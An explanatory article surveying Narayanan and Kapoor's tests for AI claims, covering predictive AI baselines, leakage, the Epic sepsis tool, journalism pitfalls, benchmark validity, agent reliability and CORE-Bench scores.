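# AI Snake Oil: Narayanan and Kapoor's tests for claims about AI

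## The authors, the book and what they call snake oil

"AI snake oil" refers to artificial intelligence products that do not work as their sellers claim, and perhaps cannot. "Snake oil" is an American idiom for fraudulent medicine. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, popularized the phrase "AI snake oil" in 2019 with a talk about software sold as a way to pick good employees. He and Sayash Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer who became his doctoral student, have since developed a set of tests, first for software that forecasts what people will do, and later for the scores AI companies publish and their predictions about the future.

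### From a talk to a research organisation

Narayanan opened his November 2019 talk at MIT with the example of a kind of hiring tool that rates job applicants from a thirty-second video, using their body language and speech patterns but not what they say. *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the annotated slides of the talk, calls one such product "an elaborate random number generator". This was mostly a suspicion at the time. In a later MIT talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, Narayanan said that an investigative journalist had since uploaded altered copies of a video, and that changes such as a bookshelf in the background or a pair of glasses produced radically different scores.

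Narayanan put the slides online expecting about twenty people to look at them. Readers downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to write an article or a book, as he and Kapoor recalled in an early post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He held off because he did not think he understood the subject well enough. In autumn 2020, Kapoor took a course on the limits of prediction that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik. The two men later worked together and found that the impressive results in a group of much-cited papers on forecasting civil wars came from errors.

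Narayanan and Kapoor started the *AI Snake Oil* newsletter in 2022, and Princeton University Press published their book of the same name in September 2024. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued against treating it as a potential superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. That September they renamed the newsletter after it. The new name marked a change of subject, from AI products already in use to the technology's medium-term future. They plan to publish a second book, expanding the essay, in 2027.

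On 10 November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor announced STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit they are founding with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), sets out plans to study how fast AI spreads into use, what slows that spread, and how close AI is to automating AI research.

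### What counts as snake oil

Under this definition, a snake oil product *does not* work and *cannot* work. A fair trial of the product can settle the first claim. The second is much harder to establish, because it means that the task itself is out of reach and no better version of the product will succeed. The authors' confidence in this second claim has varied, and the hedged versions are easier to defend. The 2019 slides use "does not and cannot work", without qualification. The newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, uses "do not (and perhaps cannot)", and Narayanan said "probably can't" in an interview for Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil*.

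In the book they add the words "as advertised", so whether a program is snake oil depends on what its seller claims it can do. The authors grant that software can usefully find broad statistical patterns in data, such as that people with jobs are more likely to repay loans, but they object that vendors sell it as far more than that. The same program could be an honest product if a company described it accurately.

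Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize two things that they don't count as snake oil. The first is hype about AI that does work. Passing a bar exam is a real achievement for a chatbot, but a headline saying that it can therefore practise law is hype. In VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI snake oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*, Narayanan said that such scores mean "virtually nothing" until someone shows that the laboratory test resembles the conditions of real use.

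Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example of hype is more complicated than they suggest. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, an outline from 2022, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outdo them within five years. Six years on, they wrote, nothing had come close to replacing radiologists, and AI for healthcare had been "failure after failure". Yet Narayanan's 2019 slides list diagnosis from medical scans among the tasks where AI was already at or beyond human accuracy. Both statements can be true if reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which is a good argument against Hinton's forecast but doesn't support dismissing AI in healthcare as a whole.

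Snake oil is also different from AI that does harm because it works. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example of harmful AI that works is face recognition for mass surveillance. In 2019, Narayanan predicted that face recognition would keep getting more accurate, and gave that as the reason to worry about it. Showing that a surveillance system makes mistakes doesn't address this worry, since fixing the mistakes makes the surveillance more effective.

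A second case comes from insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe in *AI Snake Oil* how Allstate proposed in 2013 to set its Maryland prices with software that would raise revenue without driving off too many customers. The result was what they call a "suckers list" of people facing steep increases. Customers over 62 were heavily overrepresented on it, possibly because older people shop around less. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory. They think the pricing would probably have made the company money, but they still condemn it. The case shows that people applying their tests need to ask about more than accuracy.

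### One word for many technologies

Narayanan hypothesised in 2019 that buyers fall for products that do not work because "AI" is an umbrella term. Some of the technologies it covers have made remarkable progress, the public hears about that progress, and companies call whatever they are selling AI. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was a real intellectual achievement. A tool for predicting job performance has nothing in common with AlphaGo except the label, but it gets some of the credit because of that label.

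The book opens with an analogy for this, which Spike (2024) reprinted in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* for Princeton's alumni magazine. It describes an imaginary world whose only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft is "vehicle". People argue about whether vehicles are bad for the environment, with one side thinking of bikes and the other of trucks. A breakthrough in rocketry leads customers to ask car dealers when the faster models will arrive, and swindlers profit from the confusion.

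Confusion over a word is probably only part of the explanation. A personnel department with thousands of applications and few staff has reasons to want a cheap filter, whatever it is called. The authors came to give more attention to the demand for snake oil, which is the subject of their last chapter. Reviewing the book in Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm describes its typical buyers of snake oil as nontechnical staff at underfunded institutions that the authors call "broken".

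### Sorting AI by what it is for

If the umbrella term is the problem, the solution is to divide it into narrower categories. In the 2019 talk, Narayanan sorted applications into three groups according to what limits their accuracy.

He called the first group *perception*. It includes identifying a song from a recording, recognising a face, turning speech into text and reading a medical scan. He also put deepfakes here, as a closely related technology. Perception tasks have a right answer that somebody can check, such as whether two photographs show the same person, so with enough examples and computing power a program learns the pattern and keeps improving.

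*Automating judgment* covers spam filtering, essay grading, hate speech detection and content recommendation. Reasonable people disagree about the correct answers in these tasks, so some error will always remain. Narayanan thought society had more or less decided to use these systems anyway, and that the remaining task was to govern them, for example by letting people appeal when a platform wrongly removes their posts.

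He called the group *predicting social outcomes* "fundamentally dubious". His examples were forecasts of who will commit another crime, who will do well in a job, who is a terrorist risk and which children are in danger at home. The outcome has not yet happened when the program predicts it, and much of what will determine it is not in any database. He claimed that AI is not substantially better at these tasks than a simple points system using a few facts about the person. He based this partly on a large prediction competition that Salganik had helped to run. He said the claim was falsifiable and that contrary evidence would change his mind.

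Narayanan described the scheme as crude and incomplete. It leaves out robotics and game playing, for instance. The boundaries between its categories are also unclear. Doctors sometimes disagree about what a scan shows, and in those cases diagnosis starts to look like judgment.

By the time the book came out, these categories had changed, mostly because of chatbots. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, code or other content, replaced perception as the main example of real progress. Predicting social outcomes became predictive AI, meaning software that forecasts a person's behaviour or future so that someone can make a decision about that person. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes use the term more widely, to include forecasts of machine breakdowns, but their criticism is about forecasts of people. Automating judgment shrank to a chapter on content moderation, the work of deciding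 what may stay up on social media. Their main argument there is that a program can learn from thousands of human decisions which posts count as acceptable, but cannot decide where to draw a new line, because that is a choice about values.

A problem with the newer scheme is that its categories can overlap. "Predictive" describes what a system is for, while "generative" describes how it is built, so a system can be both. The overlap was easy to ignore in 2024, when Kapoor told Princeton Engineering that generative AI was improving every year while predictive AI rested on "decades-old tools", as if each use had its own technology.

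Suppose an employer gives a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) a stack of CVs and a job description, and asks it to score each applicant out of ten. The model is generative, and it writes the score and some reasons the same way it would write a poem. But the employer reads the score as a forecast of how the applicant would do in the job, and turns people away because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor include how well a candidate will perform if hired among their examples of predictive questions. Which test applies therefore depends on how the model is used. The employer needs evidence that applicants with high scores go on to do better work than those with low scores, and that the model identifies them better than a simple method would. Fluent writing and exam results are not evidence of this.

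A language model takes in a whole CV, where older tools used a handful of fields, so the older tools' failures need not carry over to it. Kapoor's remark about those tools therefore gives no reason to expect the screener to fail, and classifying it as predictive determines only which test it must pass. Two of the book's other arguments do give reason to expect failure, since neither depends on the technology. The first is that the data leave out information that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine three defendants with identical records, of whom one is remorseful, one was wrongly arrested and one is about to offend again. No program that sees only the records can tell them apart, and CVs leave out the same kind of information. The second is that people change their behaviour to suit the system that judges them, which is easy to do with a CV.

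The same screener may also do jobs that are not predictions, such as checking whether an applicant lists a nursing licence, which has a right answer, or rating the clarity of a cover letter, which is a matter of judgment. A buyer will therefore learn very little from a single accuracy figure for the whole product.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's recent research concerns *agents*, which these schemes barely cover. An agent is a generative model set up to carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Asked to fix a fault in a program, it might read the code, change a few lines, run the program, look at the error message and try again. Developers usually report their agents' performance on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with automatic or standard grading. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) complained that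 the public tends to take rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's jobs. His team at Princeton studies what else an agent needs to be useful outside the laboratory. In the STABL announcement, Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended ones.

### Are they AI sceptics?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI is mostly fake, though the title *AI Snake Oil* has often given that impression, which was plainly mistaken by 2026. In the Seoul keynote Narayanan called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." The first of STABL's four founding theses also calls advanced AI transformative, and its founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in an early newsletter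 post that not all AI is snake oil, "far from it", and in the book they are cautiously optimistic about generative AI. Ohm called the book "two books in one", said its title fits only the half about predictive AI, and blamed the publisher's marketing department.

The marketing department is only partly to blame, though. In their 2022 outline of the book, Narayanan and Kapoor asked why myths persist if AI "can only work in a narrow domain of tasks", a phrase any AI sceptic could have written. Narayanan told VentureBeat that the speed of progress in generative AI, and especially its arrival as a consumer product, had surprised them. He said they had shifted the book's focus without changing any of their positions.

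Narayanan's tone has changed on at least one point, the automation of jobs. In 2019 he blamed advertisers and credulous media for the American public's belief that all jobs would be automated within ten years. In Seoul he objected to the idea that agents will soon take all our jobs, but then added, "Maybe that will happen."

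## Testing claims to predict what people will do

Narayanan and Kapoor's work on predictive AI supplies four questions to ask about any product that predicts a person's future. Does it beat a simple baseline? Did its developers test it without leakage, meaning without information it would not have in real life? Does it work in the places that use it? And does a good prediction lead to a good decision?

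### Does it beat a simple baseline?

A baseline is a simple method that a new system must beat before its accuracy counts as an achievement. For quantities such as school grades, researchers often measure accuracy with R². They divide the model's mean squared error (the average of its squared errors) by the mean squared error from guessing the average for everyone, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model only as accurate as guessing the average scores 0. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the model gives 0.40, R² is 1 − 0.40/0.50, or 0.2.

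Narayanan's 2019 claim about social outcomes drew on a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. The competition used data from a study that had followed families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The organisers gave entrants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and told them how half the families were doing when the child was fifteen. Entrants had to predict six outcomes for the other families: the child's grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

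The organisers received 457 applications from researchers, and 160 teams submitted valid entries. Narayanan said most people seemed to expect an R² between 0.5 and 0.8. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The baseline was a four-variable regression, a century-old way of fitting a formula to data. Three variables described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The baseline did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others.

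For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, so a more skilled team would probably not have done much better with the same data. Other data might have helped. Four thousand families is a small sample for thirteen thousand variables, and Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability is likely to vary with the outcome, the population and the time gap.

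Narayanan's second example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with a formula that used only age and number of prior offences. COMPAS, with 137 features, was right about 65% of the time and the formula about 67%. The margins of error overlap, so the formula may not be better, but the additional features gave COMPAS no visible advantage. These percentages are not R² values, and 65% is low here because predicting that no defendant would be arrested again would have been right 52% of the time. Narayanan added that the data record arrests, not crimes, so some of the tool's accuracy may come from predicting whom the police will arrest.

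### Have newer models done better?

Narayanan called his claim falsifiable, and two studies from autumn 2026 tested it. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, again used the Fragile Families data, this time to predict 484 outcomes instead of six. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and compared the best one with a regression on a single variable that their software picked automatically. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over the one-variable regression was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the one-variable regression did better.

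Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.53 for household income and 0.63 for whether the child's carer was married to the other biological parent. But even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the full procedure's median gain in R² over a one-variable baseline was only 0.06. The gain was about 0.3 for the child's height, but the automatic baseline for height used only the child's sex. When the researchers added height at age nine, the two-variable formula nearly matched the full procedure.

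A Dutch competition had more mixed results. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 987 people. Others trained their models on government registers covering about four million people, which addresses the complaint that the Fragile Families sample was too small.

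The organisers scored the entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two percentages. The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have one did, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model scored 0.76. Both used an established method that adds together many small decision trees. Newer methods did not beat it on the registers, where a transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) trained on life histories and a language model adapted to the same data each scored 0.57.

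The winners did beat a regression on a few demographic facts, such as age, education, partnership and existing children. That baseline scored 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey. The threefold gap probably overstates the winners' advantage, because the baseline predicted a birth only when it estimated the chance at above 50%, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1. Still, the result is evidence against Narayanan's claim in its general form.

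The survey data provided a much stronger baseline. A regression on one variable, whether and when people said they intended to have a child, scored 0.64, and only 38% of the entries beat it. A simple method can do well if the data include the right variable. The registers had no such variable, and machine learning found patterns in them that the short list of demographic variables didn't capture.

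Sivak and colleagues also simulated the luck involved in conception and pregnancy. They estimated that this luck alone would limit even a model given everyone's plans to an F1 score of between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register data. Chance in reproduction therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Better data or methods may remove some of the rest, so a weak result does not prove that a task is impossible.

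Neither study provides much evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The Dutch competition closed in October 2024, and Cantrell and colleagues left out the newest methods and call it an open question how well those would perform on their data. *LifeSentence* (2026) presents one such method, a language model trained on life histories with each event written out in words. Much of the evidence also comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Salganik co-wrote all three studies of life outcomes described here, Narayanan co-wrote the first, and Kapoor co-wrote the Dutch one.

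### Did the developers test it without leakage?

A model can beat every baseline in testing because the test is flawed. Developers normally train a model on part of their data, then measure its accuracy on the rest, which it has not seen. Leakage is a flaw that lets the model do well on this unseen data for reasons that will not hold in real use.

Suppose a company has 200 records on 100 former employees, two for each person, and wants to predict who will quit within five years. Half of them quit within that time, and nothing in the records is related to who did. The company picks 160 records at random for training and tests the model on the other 40. For about 32 of those 40, the same person's other record is in the training data. A model that matches records by date of birth would get those 32 right and, by guessing, about 4 of the other 8. Its measured accuracy would be about 36 out of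 40, or 90%, but its accuracy on new employees would be 50%. The company could have avoided this error by putting each person's two records either both in the training data or both in the test data.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. In some, a variable gives the answer away, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from a patient's use of drugs for it. In others, the test is easier than the real task. One study of autism, for instance, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

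Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on their project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only known cases, so they don't show what share of all papers has the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that leakage means a paper's evidence is insufficient or its claim holds more narrowly than stated, but the claim is not necessarily wrong.

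Narayanan and Kapoor's reanalysis of civil war forecasting shows how much leakage can affect results. They found 12 papers that had shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, and they found leakage in only those four. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

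The checklist that followed, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024), is meant to catch these errors before publication. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 items, which are grouped into eight sections. Among other things, scientists have to define what they are studying, justify their claim that the model has no leakage, report the uncertainty of their results and say where the results apply. Narayanan and Kapoor found leakage in a widely reported paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, an example they give in their newsletter post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

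A checklist is much less useful to a customer whose supplier keeps its data and code secret, because outsiders can't verify the answers. Leakage can also be hard to rule out even when people look for it. The organisers of the Dutch competition kept members of the same household on the same side of the train-test split, but still found a possible leak in how the national statistics office identifies unregistered couples who live together.

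### Does it work where people use it?

In 2017 Epic, a large American health software company, released a tool that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 and that hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool.

Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2021) checked the Epic Sepsis Model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, as reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The tool missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, according to MedCity News (2021).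 Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. In a thousand stays, a hospital would therefore get nearly 200 alerts and see about 70 cases of sepsis, of which the tool would catch about 23. Roughly one alert in eight would be right. The tool caught only 7% of the patients whose sepsis the clinicians had missed.

Epic disputed the Michigan study of its sepsis prediction tool. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the two sides differed over when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version of the tool.

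The sepsis case shows that a tool may perform worse than its developer reported when it is tested independently, using a definition of sepsis that doctors care about. Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate the limits of prediction, but it doesn't show that sepsis is unpredictable, since a better tool might succeed.

A tool can also fail when it is used in places unlike those its data came from. Wang and colleagues cite the Public Safety Assessment, a score that courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Its developers built it from 1.5 million cases in about 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so the score greatly overstates the danger defendants there pose, and courts detain too many of them.

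### Does a good prediction lead to a good decision?

*Against Predictive Optimization* critiques predictive AI based on machine learning. Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications, and checked eight of the most consequential ones against seven objections. Three are about accuracy: social outcomes are hard to predict, conditions change between training and use, and a system may work worse for some groups than for others. The other four would matter even if the predictions were accurate.

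- **The decision can change the outcome.** Setting a higher bail because a defendant looks likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely.
- **The data may measure the wrong thing.** Optum's ImpactPro chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. People with poor access to care cost less, however sick they are.
- **People need a way to appeal.** A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data that they had no means of challenging. Proper appeals take staff time, which eats into the savings that made the system attractive.
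- **People respond to the rule.** A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured patients whose own kidneys failed young, and so given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect them.

An accurate forecast can mislead. Suppose a hospital has always given one group of pneumonia patients intensive treatment, so few of them die. A model trained on its records will correctly rate the group as low risk. If doctors then use the rating to send these patients home, more of them will die. *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* uses pneumonia triage to make this kind of point, and calls such forecasts self-defeating prophecies.

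Wang and colleagues conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws, and they provide a list of 27 questions for checking this. In the newsletter post *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that every objection applied to all eight systems. According to the project page, however, some of the evidence was partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues also chose the eight for their consequences rather than at random, so the result is weak evidence about the other 39, and weaker still about the whole category.

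### Is a weak formula still better than a person?

If a court stops using a risk score, a judge still has to decide whom to release, and the judge may predict even worse than the score. Narayanan conceded much of this in a note he added to his 2019 slides but left out of the talk. He wrote that in many fields simple formulas predict better than experts with years of training, because different people judge the same case differently, and the same person may judge it differently at different times.

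Dressel and Farid's study seemed to suggest otherwise for crime. They asked untrained people recruited online to predict who would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time, close to the 65% for COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But the original design had helped the participants by showing them only a few relevant facts about each defendant and telling them after every guess whether they were right, which judges often never learn.

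Lin and colleagues then tried three other data sets, and the algorithms outperformed the participants on all of them. In one set, 9% of offenders returned to prison. When participants had fuller case descriptions and no feedback, the half of the offenders they rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% for random picks. LSI-R, an existing scored checklist, reached 74%, and the researchers' own logistic regression reached 80%. The participants were not judges, so the gap for professionals could be smaller, but the result agrees with much earlier research comparing people with formulas.

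These findings are compatible with Narayanan's view that complexity adds little, since the winning method was a standard regression and his slides recommended simple scoring rules as a transparent alternative to AI. They are more awkward for *Against Predictive Optimization*. Some of its objections also apply to judges, who can treat arrests as a stand-in for crime and whose hunches are also hard to appeal. A hand-made points system falls outside the paper's definition, which requires machine learning, yet it can have the same trouble with bad data, changed conditions and people who game the rules. Presuming a system illegitimate makes sense only if the decisions people would make without it are no worse. More practically, Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check, before adopting a complex model, whether it is more accurate than simple models or experts in the intended setting,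 and whether any improvement is worth the cost.

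## Testing benchmark scores and reports of real-world use

Most people hear about a new AI system from a news story before they see any evidence about it. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists common flaws in these stories. Kapoor and Narayanan's later work examines the evidence these stories rely on, mainly benchmark scores and figures on how many people use AI.

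### Reading a headline

Kapoor and Narayanan drew the checklist from more than 50 articles in The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. The checklist has four groups of pitfalls: misleading comparisons between software and people, exaggerated or unsupported claims, too much trust in company spokespeople, and too little discussion of limitations.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Narayanan and Kapoor counted nine problems in a September 2019 CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The headline compares software with specialists, although the software does only a small part of what a doctor does to reach a diagnosis (pitfall 4). The article describes the software's technique, deep learning, as emulating human intelligence, although it finds patterns in data (pitfall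 3). The picture shows a robot arm shaking a person's hand, but the study was about medical images (pitfall 2). The study found that fewer than 1% of papers on AI tools followed robust reporting practices. The article left until the end an expert's comment that the poor state of testing was the real story (pitfall 14).

The headline may still be true. A scientific review had reached roughly the same conclusion, and Narayanan himself said much the same about medical scans in his 2019 slides. The checklist helps readers notice when an article gives weak support for a claim, but they still have to look at the studies to find out whether the claim is true.

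Part of the checklist is out of date. Pitfall 1 is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon do so. That was a reasonable warning in 2022, when the example was a New York Times sentence about AI taking over grading. Agents now work for hours without anyone approving each step. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent wrote a phone app and submitted it to Apple in 45 minutes. A journalist who always avoided pitfall 1 would now misinform readers. The warning against pitfall 16, playing down the human work behind a system, is still useful because it leads readers to ask how much help the agent had.

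Pitfall 7, unjustified claims about future progress, has a similar problem. Its example was a 2021 prediction that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the checklist came out. Kapoor and Narayanan had objected only that the prediction lacked evidence, but a reader could easily have thought they were calling it wrong. Pitfall 6 is uncritically comparing AI to the industrial revolution. Narayanan now makes that comparison himself, though he argues for it at length.

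### Why a score can be too high or too low

A model can score well on a benchmark without being much use in practice. To grade a task automatically, the benchmark's designers have to specify exactly what counts as success, and developers can then train a model on similar tasks graded the same way. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some platforms that run benchmarks are also used for training. Keeping the test questions secret gives limited protection if the training tasks closely resemble them. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work, such as vague instructions and unexpected events.

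A test can also have low *construct validity*, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is said to measure very well. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that passing the bar exam doesn't show that a chatbot can do a lawyer's job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, but the exam gives a lot of weight to recalling legal knowledge, which language models do well, and little to skills such as preparing a filing, where good lawyers disagree about strategy. They think the only sure way to measure usefulness is to build the application and try it with professionals in realistic conditions.

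A score can also be too low. An agent that can book a hotel may fail because the website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. A person could solve the puzzle for it, but not in every one of several hundred test runs. Cost also limits what benchmarks can test. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 having Claude build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost $2 million per run.

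### Would anyone accept the work?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have turned down about half of the fixes that passed.

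That figure already allows for strict reviewing. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, without saying which fixes were human-written. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%. On this adjusted scale, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

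Kapoor and colleagues cite this work as showing that maintainers do not accept most passing solutions. That is true of the unadjusted figures, but it leaves out that the maintainers also rejected a third of the human fixes. METR is more careful and does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Approval seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release.

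Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a project's tests may be too strict for a benchmark because a developer wrote them to check one particular fix. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems. A benchmark can also include the maintainers' standards from the start. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the software company Cognition, describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and defined what they would accept, and it reports that the best models of mid-2026 still struggled. But if software can check whether work meets those standards, developers can also train models to meet them.

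### Does the agent succeed every time?

Most benchmark scores come from a single run, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task if it tried again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, where the agent deals with airline customers. They dropped another 24 airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors.

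The team defined twelve measures in four groups. *Consistency* is whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost. *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently. *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

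To measure consistency of results, they ran each task five times and scored it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Suppose two agents both have 60% accuracy on 100 tasks. One always completes the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1 on every task. The other succeeds three times out of five on every task, so it scores 0.04 on each. The first is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

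To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is 90% confident gets 0.99 for the task if it succeeded and 0.19 if it failed.

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA. According to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by the software vendor causaLens, the February preprint showed accuracy on GAIA rising by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These rates are only a rough guide because Rabanser and colleagues later corrected an error in their consistency calculation and changed the set of models, though their main conclusion stayed the same. Most agents still performed well when tools failed, but many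 did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones.

The overall score probably makes progress look slower than many users would find it. It excludes safety, where recent models improved markedly, because the researchers did not want an average to hide rare disasters. Two ninths of the score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which matters to an auditor but not much to a customer who only wants the right refund. Still, the agents' results were inconsistent even when measured separately from their steps and resource use.

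In *New Paper*, their newsletter post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also answer a more basic objection, that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. They say unattended work with high stakes needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track for that. They concede that if the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. But they expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a guess that can be checked against results from later models.

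### What happened to CORE-Bench

Kapoor and Narayanan also build benchmarks, and one produced a score that was far too low. CORE-Bench, from 2024, tests whether an agent can take the code and data from a published paper, run them and answer questions about the results. It draws on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, according to Princeton's *SAgE*. The best agent initially scored around 20%.

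In late November 2025 the Princeton team reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model from Anthropic, scored 42%. Carlini told them it did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. Agent software, or a "scaffold", is the program that gives a model tools and returns their results to it. The team checked, and Kapoor published the new figures on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

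| Model | Princeton's agent software | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

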